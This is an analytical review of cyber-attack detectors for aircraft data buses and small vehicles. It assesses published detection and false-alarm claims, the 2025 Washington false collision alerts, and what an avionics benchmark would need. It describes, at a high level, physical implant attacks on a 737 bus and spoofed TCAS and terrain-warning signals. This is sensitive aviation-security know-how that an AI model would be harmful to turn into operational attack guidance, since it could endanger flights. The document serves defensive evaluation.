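The test used ten transmitters, two in a piece of commercial test equipment and eight on two evaluation boards from a chip manufacturer. The receivers were on the same kind of board and in a proprietary avionics device. All transmitters sent the same six message values, which is a strength of the design because the detector could not tell the transmitters apart by content.

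The researchers recorded 4,920 words for each of 26 combinations of transmitter and receivers. A 32-bit word lasts 0.32 milliseconds at 100,000 bits per second, so the recordings total about 41 seconds of transmission. The detector caught rogue transmitters within 50 milliseconds and a rogue receiver in under three seconds. The reported false-alarm rate was near zero per second, but 41 seconds of data from a laboratory bench cannot rule out a rate of 0.001 per second, which would mean 3.6 false alarms per flight hour.

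The rogue-receiver result covers a swapped receiver combined with a change to the wiring. Adding a receiver without removing another made no significant difference to the signal.

Wool and Gilboa Markevich did not test an attacker who adds a second transmitter while the legitimate one stays connected. They described this attack as "actually not possible to perform" on an ARINC 429 bus, which allows only one transmitter. When they connected two, communication failed, but they did not claim that it always would, and they acknowledged that special hardware might allow two transmitters to work on one bus.

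### Bus Driver

Hardware of this kind appeared soon afterwards. *Security Testing Tools for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (Crow, 2022) describes Bus Driver, a device that plugs into an unused port on the bus. It can suppress the legitimate transmitter's messages and substitute its own, without removing the transmitter or cutting a wire.

Crow and colleagues presented a later account, *Design and Implementation of a Physical Implant Attack on the Boeing 737*, at the USENIX Security Symposium on 13 August 2026. Patringenaru reports in *Researchers Use a Physical Device to Take Over Electronics in a Boeing 737* that they demonstrated the attack on a bench with real 737 parts and software, changing the planned flight path and data that could make a take-off unsafe. The attack requires a lot of planning and engineering, followed by physical access, which the researchers estimate would take under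 60 seconds.

Wool and Gilboa Markevich released their detector paper in March 2020, and Crow's team first reported the vulnerability to Boeing that April. Readers of the detector paper could not have known that a working attack outside its test would exist within weeks. Crow's dissertation first described the attack publicly two years later.

Crow gives mixed evidence on whether the fingerprinting detector could catch Bus Driver. In a figure caption, Crow calls the waveform during the attack "nearly indistinguishable" from a legitimate transmission, but notes in the text that it has more noise and a slightly different voltage. Elsewhere, Crow cites the fingerprinting paper and says that this approach would be able to detect the attack, since altered messages look different even on casual inspection with an oscilloscope.

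That expectation is plausible, because Wool and Gilboa Markevich could distinguish even transmitters of the same model. But the dissertation reports no test of a fingerprinting detector against Bus Driver. The detector might flag the extra noise at once, or it might need a lower threshold that also causes more false alarms. The 2020 figure doesn't show which would happen, because that test included only replaced transmitters and changes to receivers.

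To answer the question, a team would have to run a frozen copy of the detector on a bus with the device attached. The test should include periods when the device only listens and periods when it changes a few messages. A replaced transmitter sends every word on the bus, so the detector's suspicion counter can rise quickly, but the counter has time to fall again when most words are genuine. The claim that the detector can find technician attacks before take-off also needs a new test, because a device that only listens at the gate may leave nothing in the signal to detect.

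Crow also describes practical problems with voltage detectors. A detector has to take and process several million samples per second. Changes in temperature and supply voltage can shift the signal, and engineers have to recalibrate the detector after a legitimate equipment replacement. A bench test at one temperature would not resolve these problems, even if the detector caught every altered message.

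Crow expects a detector that checks only message timing to miss the attack when the device changes the content but not the timing. Trask and colleagues explain that the message format's parity bit provides only simple error detection, so the format offers little protection either. A detector that checks whether a flight plan or take-off weight makes sense might catch a large change but miss a small one.

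The ARINC 429 result doesn't extend to the military bus, MIL-STD-1553, where Crow's prototype weakened the legitimate signal but could not fully suppress it. Crow thinks an attack on that bus may be feasible but did not demonstrate one.

Boeing reviewed the findings, and the researchers demonstrated the attack in a Boeing laboratory. Boeing told WIRED that protections in the aircraft's design and operating environment make a real attack much less feasible and reduce the risk (Ryan, 2026, *Researchers Demonstrate 60-Second 737 Avionics Attack*). The researchers accept that pilots could take manual control and that other cockpit displays would still show some correct information. Patringenaru notes, however, that the pilots would first have to realise that something was wrong.

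Boeing's statement covers the overall risk, including airport security and the crew's response, but does not cover whether any detector would catch the device. The researchers propose removing or blocking the unused connector, adding software that can detect the attack, isolating the systems better and eventually authenticating messages. Blocking the connector would close this route without the need to estimate a detection rate.

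### The false collision alerts near Washington

On 1 March 2025, aircraft approaching Washington National Airport received alerts from their traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. The pilots saw no other aircraft, and air traffic control did not detect one. Unlike Bus Driver, a laboratory demonstration with a known cause, these alerts occurred on real flights, and their cause is still partly inferred.

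Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, reconstructed the events from public position reports, alert messages and radio recordings. They counted ten affected aircraft over about three hours. Eight received instructions to climb or descend, and there were three go-arounds (abandoned landings).

The alerts described an intruder at a fixed altitude of about 700 metres, always ahead and to the left of the aircraft that received them, and on average some 400 metres away. A real object would have had to move along with each aircraft in turn without anyone seeing it or picking it up on radar. The researchers considered a transmitter on the ground more plausible.

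They then built a program that estimates where a fixed transmitter would have to be to produce the recorded alerts. In 300,000 simulated trials, it correctly identified a fixed source 95% of the time, with an error of about 855 metres. On the Washington data, it gave a 94% probability that the transmitter was inside P-56B, a restricted area around the US vice president's residence.

The 94% depends on assuming a single fixed transmitter that behaves like the one in the researchers' model, and is not the probability that someone attacked the aircraft. The researchers also reproduced false contacts on a certified avionics test set, which shows that such a transmission is possible but not that one happened that day.

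The abstract of *Unknown Target* is worded more boldly, describing "compelling evidence suggesting" that a cyber-attack on TCAS has already occurred in flight. A false radio signal is the best available explanation for the data, but "attack" also implies intent. Two members of Congress attributed the interference to the Secret Service's counter-drone systems. If they are right, the alerts may have been an unintended effect of equipment meant to protect the area. Longo and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration had given no official explanation.

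Their analysis appeared in February 2026, almost a year after the alerts. They estimated that the program, if it had been available, could have narrowed the location to about four square kilometres within 40 minutes, after two encounters.

*On a Collision Course*, by Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, had already described wireless attacks on TCAS in August 2024. It focused mainly on a newer radio protocol, while the Washington contacts used an older one that TCAS still accepts. A test set built from the 2024 attacks would have contained false aircraft, but not ones created this way.

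No published result shows how an onboard detector performed during the Washington alerts, so the alerts can't confirm or refute any particular detection rate. If the false signal came in by radio, the TCAS unit was genuine and could have passed on its warnings with the right voltage, order and timing, so a detector on the data bus would have needed other evidence, such as radar data or the intruder's implausible movement from one aircraft to the next. But a single aircraft has no record of the others' alerts unless it receives their broadcasts.

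The case would also be hard to label in a dataset. Someone labelling the flights in April 2025 could have marked the alerts as normal operation, equipment faults, interference or an attack. Even now, the evidence supports at most the label "false radio contact, intent unknown". If a detector flagged those flights, the choice of label would determine whether that counted as a true positive or a false positive.

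## Published avionics and vehicle studies, checked one by one

By 2024 nobody had publicly reported detecting a cyber-attack on an actual aircraft, according to Harlow, Lachine and Roberge's *Anomaly Detection for the MIL-STD-1553B Multiplex Data Bus Using an LSTM Autoencoder*. Published detection rates for avionics therefore come from attacks that researchers staged, usually on a laboratory bus.

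### Stan and colleagues: three attacks on a 1553 bus

Stan and colleagues built a testbed from three PCs and the same kind of 1553 hardware that operational platforms use. They ran it in two configurations, each with a bus controller and one compromised terminal. The larger configuration also had 16 ordinary terminals and carried 21 different messages. The smaller had one ordinary terminal and carried five.

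In the larger configuration, the compromised terminal sent fake data during idle time on the bus, overwriting another terminal's data. In the smaller one, it waited until the operator started a special operation, then either broadcast false data in the controller's name or sent so many commands that messages collided.

| Attack | Training time | Attack messages in test | Normal messages in test |
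|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting data | 4.5 seconds | 324 | 9,675 |
| False broadcasts | 4.0 seconds | 761 | 5,069 |
| Flooding | 4.2 seconds | 2,347 | 4,175 |

The detector classified all 22,351 messages correctly. The attacks were new to the detector, because the Markov chain was trained only on normal traffic and the threshold was the lowest probability of any two-message sequence in that traffic.

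The test included only about 46 seconds of normal traffic, though, given that the larger configuration carries about 1,012 normal messages per second and the smaller one 250. There were no false alarms in that time, but by the rule of three this supports only the claim that the false alarm rate is below about 230 per flight hour. Detecting all three attacks supports a detection rate above 37%.

The attacks were also easy to detect in one respect, because all three add messages to a fixed schedule. A program that counted the messages in each 20-millisecond cycle might have caught them too, but the paper includes no such baseline.

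Stan and colleagues also had two logs from a real 1553 system, which they could not describe for confidentiality reasons. The logs last 68 and 83 seconds and contain no attacks, so they can only be used to measure false alarms. On the first log, false alarms stopped after about three seconds of training. On the second, they fell to near zero after five seconds and dropped again about 17 seconds later.

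A "near zero" false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. The second log has 573 messages per second, so one false alarm in 10,000 messages would mean 206 per hour. The late improvement also suggests that some normal patterns are too rare to show up in a few seconds of training. A message that the controller sends only when the landing gear comes down might not appear in 83 seconds, and the detector would flag it the first time it did.

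Stan and colleagues concede that their detector will probably miss attacks that change only data or status words, and messages that a false sender sends in the right order at the right time. They propose adding one module that checks each sender's electrical signal and another that checks the data, but in 2017 they had built neither. They showed that a program on a real 1553 bus can learn a simple schedule within seconds and flag messages that break it.

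### MAIDENS and the end of an attack

Généreux and colleagues published MAIDENS, another 1553 detector, in 2020. It uses only timing. It makes histograms of timing features from attack-free traffic and raises an alarm when live traffic differs from them by more than a set percentage. They reported that it detected every attack with no false positives.

Harlow and colleagues reran MAIDENS on its original data and got the same result. They then compared it with their own detector, an autoencoder that reconstructs message sequences from 61 features. The traffic came from simulated terminals on a physical bus during a "benign" simulated flight, and a rogue device carried out the attacks. The autoencoder also caught all 15 attacks, across five scenarios, without a false positive.

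The difference was in how precisely each detector marked the start and end of an attack. The average errors were:

| Scenario | MAIDENS, start | MAIDENS, end | Autoencoder, start | Autoencoder, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command words block the whole bus | 0.38 s | 47.11 s | 0.006 s | 0.006 s |
| Status words block the whole bus | 0.45 s | 0.89 s | 0.003 s | 0.006 s |
| Status words block one terminal | 0.41 s | 0.78 s | 0.005 s | 0.004 s |
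| Status words block one sub-address | 0.81 s | 2.26 s | 0.048 s | 1.196 s |
| Hijacked terminal | 1.14 s | 0.30 s | 0.194 s | 0.059 s |

Harlow and colleagues criticise MAIDENS for missing the end of an attack by 10.27 seconds on average, which leaves an investigator with about 10,000 messages to search. Almost all of that error comes from the first scenario, and the average over the other four is about one second. The start of an attack matters more to a crew that needs a warning, and MAIDENS was within 1.2 seconds of the start on average in every scenario.

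The 47-second error matters for the claim of zero false positives. If the alarm continued for 47 seconds after the attack ended, the detector was flagging normal traffic, but counting by event still gives one correct detection. The tool that staged the attacks could not label individual messages, so the researchers had no per-message false-positive rate for either detector. They also grouped the autoencoder's flagged messages into one event until 30 seconds had passed without another. A false alarm 20 seconds after an attack would therefore lengthen the event instead of counting as a false positive.

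Fifteen detections without a miss support a detection rate above 82% if the attacks were independent. If success depended only on the scenario, there are only five independent results, and the bound falls to 55%. Even five may be too many, because three of the scenarios send a status word after a genuine command and differ only in how much of the bus they block. The hijacking method is proprietary, so another team can't repeat that test from the paper.

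MAIDENS takes its threshold from the normal baseline. Harlow and colleagues set the autoencoder's threshold by hand and don't report which recordings they looked at when choosing it. They acknowledge that it would probably need adjusting for another bus or phase of flight, and that this may take expert knowledge. The autoencoder's false-alarm rate on a new flight is therefore unknown.

Levy and colleagues report that Onodueze and Josyula tried several classifiers on data from a realistic 1553 simulator and got poor results. Levy's team attributes this to the small share of attacks in the training data.

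### What AnoMili's perfect scores cover

AnoMili, by Levy and colleagues, is the most ambitious of the 1553 detectors. It checks for added devices, false senders and unusual message sequences, and each check has its own test and result.

Both testbeds had a real 1553 bus and six physical devices. One was the bus controller, three were computers running eight simulated terminals, including navigation, radar and weapons systems, one was the attacker, and one ran AnoMili with a built-in oscilloscope. The traffic on the bus therefore came from programs imitating avionics. The paper reports ten attack scenarios but describes only six in detail, all of them message attacks. The others presumably involved connecting a device.

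**Added devices.** An extra device changes the electrical load on the bus even if it never transmits. Levy and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a few hundred voltage signals from the normal bus, then tested it on 3,000 normal signals, 3,000 recorded with an active intruder and 3,000 with a silent one. They connected the intruder at each of three points in turn. The autoencoder separated the sets without error on both testbeds.

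The 1,000 signals from one connection point are close to a single trial, because they share a device, cable and room. Three connection points, two kinds of intruder and two testbeds make 12 trials, which would support a detection rate above 78%. The researchers also used other devices as the intruder, with similar results, but give no count. Detecting a silent device is still an achievement, because a detector that reads only messages can't do it.

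The main gap is temperature. Levy and colleagues say that voltages change with the environment, but they report no temperatures and describe no way for this autoencoder to adapt. It runs when the aircraft starts, which may be in summer heat or after a freezing night. Someone would have to test whether an extra device changes the voltages more than the weather does.

**False senders.** The 99.45% comes from classifiers, one per computer, that decide whether a signal with that computer's address really came from it. Levy and colleagues trained each classifier on its own computer's signals as genuine and the other computers' signals as false. Each classifier had therefore been trained on the false senders used in its test, and the figure is not a detection rate for unseen attacks.

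The same results imply many false alarms. In the first testbed, one classifier had a false-rejection rate of 0.024. If that is a fraction, as seems likely, the classifier rejected 2.4% of the genuine signals from the computer running the mission, display and flight-management systems. (If it were a percentage, accuracy would be above 99.9%, which is higher than the paper reports.) AnoMili raises an alert for each rejected signal, so for a computer that transmits every 20 milliseconds, a 2.4% rate means 4,320 false alerts per hour. The other classifiers for legitimate computers had lower false-rejection rates, between zero and 0.6%, but 0.6% at the same transmission rate still means 1,080 false alerts per hour. A counter that waits for several rejections, like the one in the ARINC 429 fingerprinting study, might remove most of these alerts, but Levy and colleagues don't describe one.

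Each classifier retrains itself on every signal it accepts so that it can follow changes in the environment. The researchers assume these changes are gradual, which is plausible during a flight but less so between flights, when an aircraft may cool by 30 degrees while the detector is off. They recognise that retraining could let an attacker poison the classifier, and rely on the start-up check to ensure that no malicious device is present. That check would not catch a device connected after start-up, or a compromised computer that was on the bus all along.

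**Message sequences.** The "perfect results" come from the third part, which trained on about 20,000 normal messages. Its attacks were unseen, as in the earlier study by Stan and colleagues. AnoMili also names the feature that contributed most to each alarm, using a decision tree that approximates the detector:

| Attack | Most influential feature |
|---|---|
| Navigation unit sends a false location to the cockpit display | Number of data words |
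| Bus controller sends a reset command to the weapons system | Type of command |
| Navigation unit replays the user's steering command | Time since previous message |
| Radar unit floods the bus with steering commands | Time since previous message |
| Bus controller leaks secret data through the lighting controller | Destination address |
| Radar unit overloads the flight-management system with data | Number of data words |

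The detector in the first row doesn't check the contents of messages, so it could not have detected that the location was false. It apparently flagged the attack because the message had an unusual length. Like the Markov chain, it would miss a false location in a message of normal length and timing. The voltage check wouldn't flag that message either, because it would correctly identify the navigation unit as the sender.

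In every row, the attack changed something the detector measures directly. A list of permitted addresses, commands and lengths, with a time range for each message, might have caught all six attacks. The perfect score on the older data from Stan and colleagues doesn't show an advance in detection either, because the Markov chain had already scored perfectly on those attacks. Levy and colleagues support their other claims better, such as the claim that their detector can explain its alarms.

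Levy and colleagues conclude that every part of their detector except the voltage checks can move from one 1553 system to another without retraining. To test this, they trained the message detector on the first testbed and ran it on the second. It caught every attack message, with a precision between 0.98 and 1.00.

The two testbeds had an identical specification, so both used the same addresses, messages and schedule. The result supports moving the detector between two aircraft of the same type with the same software, but not to another type, where much of the normal traffic would use combinations the detector had not encountered before.

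Even in this easy transfer, the precision figures imply roughly 13 false alarms among about 41,400 normal messages. Levy and colleagues don't report how long they recorded, but at the message rates of the two earlier testbeds, this would be 300 to 1,200 false alarms per hour. The two sets of computers may have differed slightly in timing.

The origin of some of the test data is also unclear, and only the researchers can resolve it. Three of the six sets, with 5,837, 6,529 and 10,022 messages, are each exactly one message larger than a test log in the paper by Stan and colleagues, yet the table lists them as recordings from the second testbed. The two papers share two authors, and Levy and colleagues used the older logs elsewhere in their evaluation, so the table may mix up details of the two datasets. However, the shares of attack messages in two of the three sets differ widely from those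 in the older logs, so not all the details can come from those logs.

AnoMili can also block messages sent under a false address without relying on anomaly detection. A small addition to each computer's bus hardware checks the source address of every outgoing message and blocks the message if the address isn't on a permitted list. In the tests, only legitimate sources could write to the bus. This is stronger evidence than a detection rate because engineers can verify the rule by inspecting it. But every transceiver needs the new hardware, and a compromised navigation unit could still send false positions under its own address.

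### Thirteen recorded words on ARINC 429

Studies of the civil bus lack realistic data. Trask and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research institute, object that the only ARINC 429 detector they could find had been trained on evaluation boards. This is the fingerprinting detector, whose test included replaced transmitters but nothing like Bus Driver.

Trask and colleagues give several reasons why evaluation boards are a poor stand-in. The boards produce signals within the standard but are not avionics. The fingerprinting team chose message contents that covered every kind of signal segment, so the messages don't resemble normal traffic. They also used even parity, which makes every message invalid under the standard.

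Unusual contents and wrong parity would ruin a test of a detector that reads messages, but they matter less for a voltage detector because they have little effect on how quickly a transmitter's voltage rises. Trask and colleagues themselves note that the leading edge of a pulse is enough to identify the sender. The stronger objection is that ten transmitters on test equipment can't show how much real avionics units vary with age, wiring and installation.

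To get better data, the team connected a real Honeywell ground-proximity warning unit to a real Garmin cockpit display and fed both from a flight simulator. The attack device was a commercial bus tester, small enough for an attacker to leave in an aircraft. When the simulated aircraft crossed a set line near Washington Dulles airport, a relay disconnected the warning unit and connected the tester, which replayed a terrain warning every 100 milliseconds. The display kept switching to its terrain page, so the pilot lost the navigation map. The only known remedy in flight was to restart the display twice.

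The attack shows what false messages can do to real equipment. The voltage recordings are much more limited. They contain ten words from the warning unit and three from the attack device, which together last less than a twentieth of a second. The warning unit's voltage changed at 5.05 volts per microsecond and the attack device's at 0.94, a difference that is visible on an oscilloscope and that a one-line rule could detect.

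A second warning unit of the same model would make a harder test, because a detector has to tell an attacker's unit from the original and still accept the original as its signal ages. The dataset has only one genuine transmitter and one false one, so it can't be used to measure either ability. Trask and colleagues say they would not expect their traces to match those of any given aircraft, since cable length and the number of receivers affect the signal. They tested no detector and list this as future work. Their message logs may be more useful than the traces, because they contain what a real unit sends.

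### Detectors inside avionics computers

A detector that monitors a program from within the computer could catch attacks that never disturb the bus. Published studies of such detectors mostly examine whether they fit on the computer.

The cockpit-display study by Damien and colleagues also included a module that injects attacks. They write in the abstract that the implementation demonstrates the detector's efficiency, but the abstract contains no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of attacks. The study is evidence that the design can run alongside a representative avionics function.

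In *Building Defensive Self-Knowledge Using Embedded Machine Learning in Avionics*, Depaillat, Baumard and Paradinas (2023) used a real flight management system, the computer that handles navigation and fuel planning. One European avionics company supplied the software, and another supplied the operating system. The software runs on two of the four cores on a processor board common in avionics. The detector runs on the third, and the researchers reserved the fourth for launching attacks.

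The detector records system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), six hardware counters and the time. It learns normal behaviour as a dynamic Bayesian network, which describes how the probability of each value depends on other values, including earlier ones. The team trained it on 20 flights of 30 to 90 minutes each, a total of 10 to 30 hours.

Collecting one item took 82 to 113 nanoseconds, and the detector needed 22 megabytes of memory. The supplier judged the extra load minimal, and the flight management software needed no changes. These results met two of the team's three criteria.

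The 2023 paper reports no result for the third criterion, the highest possible detection rate with no false positives. The researchers had not yet built the attacks or run the detector on normal flights outside the training set. Their planned attacks are unusually varied, including altered trajectory calculations, false sensor data, injected code and Rowhammer, which changes stored values by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. They exclude attacks on the operating system because the detector depends on it.

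Depaillat and colleagues expect new attacks to change how the program runs and so trigger an alarm. The tests have to check this assumption, because if Rowhammer altered one digit of a waypoint's coordinates, the program might make the same system calls as before while the aircraft flew to the wrong place.

They also plan to measure the false-positive rate and adjust the detector until the rate is 0%. Any detector can reach 0% on a fixed set of flights if engineers raise the threshold far enough, so the result would be meaningful only if measured on other flights. They cite earlier detectors based on system calls that had an accuracy above 90% but false-positive rates of up to 15%. For a detector that makes one decision per second, a 15% rate means 540 false alarms per hour.

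### What was new to ROBOCOP, and how fast it reacted

ROBOCOP is the clearest case of a vehicle detector whose makers claim it catches zero-day attacks. Kaur and colleagues used a public dataset of 452 benign and malicious programs for the F1-tenth car. The four classes of malicious programs distort sensor readings, alter the controller's settings, change speed commands, and change steering commands. For the zero-day test, the researchers left each class out of training in turn and tested the detector on it.

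| Missing class | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 85% | 93% |
| Controller | 91% | 92% |
| Speed | 89% | 97% |
| Steering | 83% | 93% |

This is a leave-one-family-out test, which is stronger than most in this field, and the paper properly reports a result for each family. "Zero-day" here means a class of malicious program missing from training. Each test started with the malicious program already available to run, so none involved breaking into the car through an unknown vulnerability.

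The attack families are also fairly similar. When steering attacks are left out of training, speed attacks remain, and both change limits, scaling factors or equations in the code that drives the actuators. All the programs come from the same car's code. The researchers don't report how many programs each class contains, so readers can't calculate a confidence bound for the 93%.

The figures are accuracies, and the paper gives no separate false-positive rate for the zero-day test. For the ordinary test, where the training data included all classes, it reports a precision of 0.95, a miss rate of 2% and an F1 of 0.93. That precision and miss rate would normally give an F1 of 0.96, so the researchers may have averaged the three figures differently.

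The second stage monitors the car while it drives. It receives sensor readings, commands and control errors, and decides at each moment whether to continue or stop. It learned this in a simulator through reinforcement learning, with larger rewards for earlier correct decisions. Kaur and colleagues then tried 20 new attacks that the first stage had failed to identify, in simulation and on a real car in a hallway.

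According to the abstract, ROBOCOP identifies attacks in less than seven seconds. In the illustrated run, the compromised car crashed after 17 seconds without ROBOCOP and stopped after seven with it. Across the full set, however, the car stopped within a quarter of the total run time in 18 of 20 cases. That limit is 12 seconds for a simulated lap but up to a minute for the four-minute hallway run. In the other two cases, one car stopped after 30% of the run time and one crashed. Nineteen successes in 20 support a rate above 78% for stopping before a crash, but they don't show how often the car stops within seven seconds.

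A seven-second detection delay might be acceptable for a slow drift in cruise, but it is much too long for some attacks near the ground. An airliner approaching at 140 knots covers about 500 metres in seven seconds and, on a normal three-degree path, descends almost 90 feet. If an attack on the elevator began at 100 feet, the aircraft would be about one second from the runway when the alarm came, even if the attack had not steepened the descent.

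A larger difference is how the vehicle can respond to an alarm. A small car can stop safely, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so an alarm must lead to another source of control, such as the pilot or a separate computer. ROBOCOP's stop command also resets the controller to its last known good state, which would help in flight only if that state were still suitable and the malicious program did not run again. The paper doesn't report how often the monitor stopped a healthy car. In a hallway, a false stop delays the car by a few seconds, but resetting a flight controller during a landing could be dangerous.

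Kaur and colleagues' system depends on the robot and controller it was built for, and they leave removing that dependence to future work. They do show that a detector of this kind can run on a small vehicle's computer, recognise malicious programs of a class missing from training and often stop the car in time.

### Drones and position broadcasts

Drone researchers can collect real flight data far more easily than avionics researchers can. The UAV-SEAD collection has 1,396 real flights, while the real 1553 logs described above total two and a half minutes. But Tan and colleagues tested their drone detector on faults, not attacks. Its false-positive rate of 2.33% would also mean 84 false alarms per hour if it made one decision per second and nobody merged the alarms.

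Results from the 2025 study of ADS-B position broadcasts can't replace a test of a detector on a data bus, because a compromised computer could send false commands inside an aircraft while the broadcasts remained correct.

### The studies side by side

The strongest common finding is that detectors on the 1553 bus caught every staged attack that disturbed the bus schedule. Teams in Israel and Canada each found this using different methods and testbeds, so other detectors of this kind would probably catch such attacks too. The table lists what each study tested and how much normal operation its false-alarm figure is based on.

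| Study | Platform and normal data | Attacks | Unseen in training? | Result | Normal operation tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan and colleagues | Laboratory 1553 bus; two logs from a real system | 3 | Yes | All caught, no false alarms in the laboratory | About 46 seconds in the laboratory; up to 151 seconds of real logs |
| MAIDENS, rerun by Harlow and colleagues | Simulated flight on a physical 1553 bus | 15, in five scenarios | Yes | All caught, no false alarms by event | Not reported |
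| Harlow and colleagues, autoencoder | Same recordings | Same 15 | Yes, but source of threshold not reported | All caught, no false alarms by event | Not reported |
| Levy and colleagues | Two laboratory 1553 buses with one specification | 10 scenarios, six described | Yes for messages and added devices; no for false senders | Perfect for messages and added devices; over 99.45% accuracy for false senders | Not reported |
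| Trask and colleagues | Real ARINC 429 units with a flight simulator | 1 | No detector tested | Attack disabled the navigation map | None |
| Damien and colleagues | Cockpit display on a modular avionics computer | Injected; number not in abstract | Not in abstract | No rates in abstract | Not in abstract |
| Depaillat and colleagues | Flight management system, 20 training flights | None yet | No attacks tested | Low computing cost | None outside training |
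| Kaur and colleagues | 452 programs for a small car; simulator and hallway | 4 classes, plus 20 crafted attacks | Yes, one class at a time | 93% accuracy; 19 of 20 crashes prevented | Not reported |

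## What a benchmark for avionics would need

Each avionics study used its own bus, normal traffic and attacks, so nobody can rank the detectors by comparing their scores. A shared benchmark would give every detector the same test and let someone other than the developers choose the attacks.

### Lessons from earlier contests

Network researchers have had such tests since 1998, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid MIT Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detectors. The laboratory simulated the traffic of an air force base. It gave research groups seven weeks of recordings with the attacks labelled, then scored their detectors on two more weeks without labels. By the laboratory's account, the best systems caught 63% to 93% of familiar attacks at ten false alarms a day, but missed roughly half of the new denial-of-service attacks and new break-ins from outside. In a second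 round in 1999, all the detectors missed the same ten of the 58 attack types.

Scoring the new attacks separately exposed a weakness that an average would have hidden. But John McHugh argued in a 2000 critique that the laboratory had never shown that its artificial normal traffic resembled real traffic, which contains plenty of odd but harmless packets. The count of ten false alarms a day may therefore apply only to the simulation. In 2003 Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found that a counter in the packet header took values in some attacks that it never took in normal traffic, so a detector could catch those attacks by recognizing the tool that generated them. Researchers still use NSL-KDD, a descendant of the 1998 data, although its attacks have been public for decades.

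In BATADAL, a later contest, seven teams tried to find attacks in simulated data from a town's water network. Half of each score depended on how soon the detector raised an alarm, which is worth copying. The winning team compared the readings with predictions from EPANET, the hydraulic program that the organisers had used to generate the data. The method is legitimate, but a real network never matches its simulator so well. The test contained only seven attacks, and catching all seven is only enough evidence for a detection rate of at least 65%.

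In 2016 the iTrust research centre let six teams attack its real SWaT water plant while researchers' detectors ran alongside. The attackers could choose their methods and react to what the plant did, which a fixed recording doesn't allow. But a live exercise happens only once, so a detector built a year later can be compared with the others only if the organisers recorded everything it would have read.

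### The requirements

Some of the requirements below come from published recommendations. The others are inferences from ways in which earlier tests misled people.

| Requirement | False conclusion it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flights from several aircraft, seasons and software versions | A low false-alarm rate on one aircraft in summer holds for the whole fleet | Inferred from the drift that Shi and colleagues measured |
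| Labelled equipment faults | A detector of broken equipment is a detector of attacks | Recommended by Tantawy |
| Separate labels for maintenance and jamming | Every unusual flight without a planted attack is normal | Inferred from the Washington collision alerts |
| Real avionics units on the bus | A detector that accepts traffic written from the standard will accept real traffic | Recommended by Trask and colleagues |
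| A written threat model for each attack | Catching a replaced transmitter means catching an added one | Inferred from Bus Driver |
| Attacks graded by effect and subtlety | Catching gross attacks means catching believable ones | Inferred from the gas-pipeline results of Kus and colleagues |
| Sealed attacks, made after developers freeze their detectors | A detector that fits published attacks will catch new ones | Withheld labels follow DARPA; the rest is inferred |
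| False alarms per flight hour, with an upper bound | 99% accuracy means few false alarms | Inferred from Axelsson's base-rate argument |
| Detection delay compared with time to harm | An alarm after the damage counts as a success | Inferred from the delays that Puccetti and Ceccarelli plotted |
| Largest undetected deviation | Catching every fixed attack limits an informed attacker | Proposed by Urbina and colleagues |
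| Processor time and memory on the target computer | A detector that keeps up on a laptop will keep up on an aircraft | Inferred from the constraints that Damien and colleagues list |
| A simple baseline | A high score shows that a complex detector was necessary | Inferred from the one-line rules of Wu and Keogh |

### Recording normal flights

If the organisers can record 12 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, they could release the recordings from eight for development and keep the other four for the test. Those four would supply 12,000 hours, or 3,000 in each season, which is enough to test a claim of fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Some test flights should take place after a software update that the development recordings don't cover.

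Storing the messages is easy. An ARINC 429 bus carries at most 100,000 bits per second, or 45 megabytes an hour, so 12,000 hours from one bus would take up about 540 gigabytes before timestamps. Voltages take up far more space. Trask and colleagues sampled theirs 12.5 million times a second, and their oscilloscope could hold only 10 milliseconds at that rate. At one byte per sample, 12,000 hours would fill 540 terabytes for each bus.

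The organisers could instead record a tenth of a second of voltage every minute. This would give 20 hours of signal in 900 gigabytes and still cover every season and temperature. However, 20 hours without a false alarm supports only the claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.15 per hour. To support a lower rate, the organisers would have to run a voltage detector on the aircraft and log its alarms.

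A benchmark would take its normal flights from aircraft and its attacks from a laboratory rig, because the attacks can't be run on real flights. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) consider independent security tests on airliners already in service. The FAA replied that such tests could corrupt aircraft systems and endanger safety.

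This split could repeat the problem with SWaT's separate recordings, because a detector might learn to tell the rig from an aircraft. The rig therefore needs its own normal runs, alternating with the attacks, and the detector should use one threshold throughout. If it raises many more alarms on normal rig runs than on real flights, its detection rate on the rig may not carry over to an aircraft.

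### Labelling what went wrong

Each label needs evidence that doesn't come from the detectors under test:

| Label | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Attack | The log of the tool that injected it |
| Equipment fault | What mechanics found, or the log of a fault created on the rig |
| Maintenance change | Work records with the replaced part and the date |
| Jamming or false satellite signals | A separate receiver, or reports from other aircraft nearby |
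| Unexplained | Disagreement between reviewers who worked separately |

Tantawy suggests recording the controller's rules and settings as well. If the controller follows its rules but the machine no longer responds as physics predicts, something has probably failed. If the controller issues a command that its rules would not produce, an attack is likely. This works for a hijacked controller, but a false reading would look like a failure, because an autopilot that receives a false altitude responds exactly as designed while the altitude disagrees with the physics. The attack tool's log is better evidence of whether an attack took place.

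Jamming will be hard to label from official records. According to GAO's September 2026 report, the FAA lacks full real-time monitoring of radio threats, so it can investigate incidents only after someone reports them. The US Department of Transportation accepted all nine of the report's recommendations, so these records may improve. Until they do, a flight may have had interference even if no one reported it.

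Specialists disagree about whether jamming counts as a cyber-attack. RTCA's *Guidance for Security Event Management* (2023), an industry document, counts jamming and spoofing as attacks even when they leave the avionics intact, but it quotes a definition of unauthorised electronic interaction that excludes electromagnetic disturbance. Developers should therefore declare before the test which labels their detector is meant to raise an alarm for.

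### Triton and the choice of testbed

A real aircraft would be the most faithful testbed. The US Department of Homeland Security acquired a working Boeing 757 for security research, but such an aircraft is expensive to buy, operate and maintain. *Triton* (Crow, Farinholt and colleagues) describes a cheaper alternative built around Boeing 737 parts. Kirill Levchenko, one of the team, said they couldn't buy an aeroplane but could easily get 737 parts from suppliers and even eBay (Farrow, 2019, *Interview with Kirill Levchenko*).

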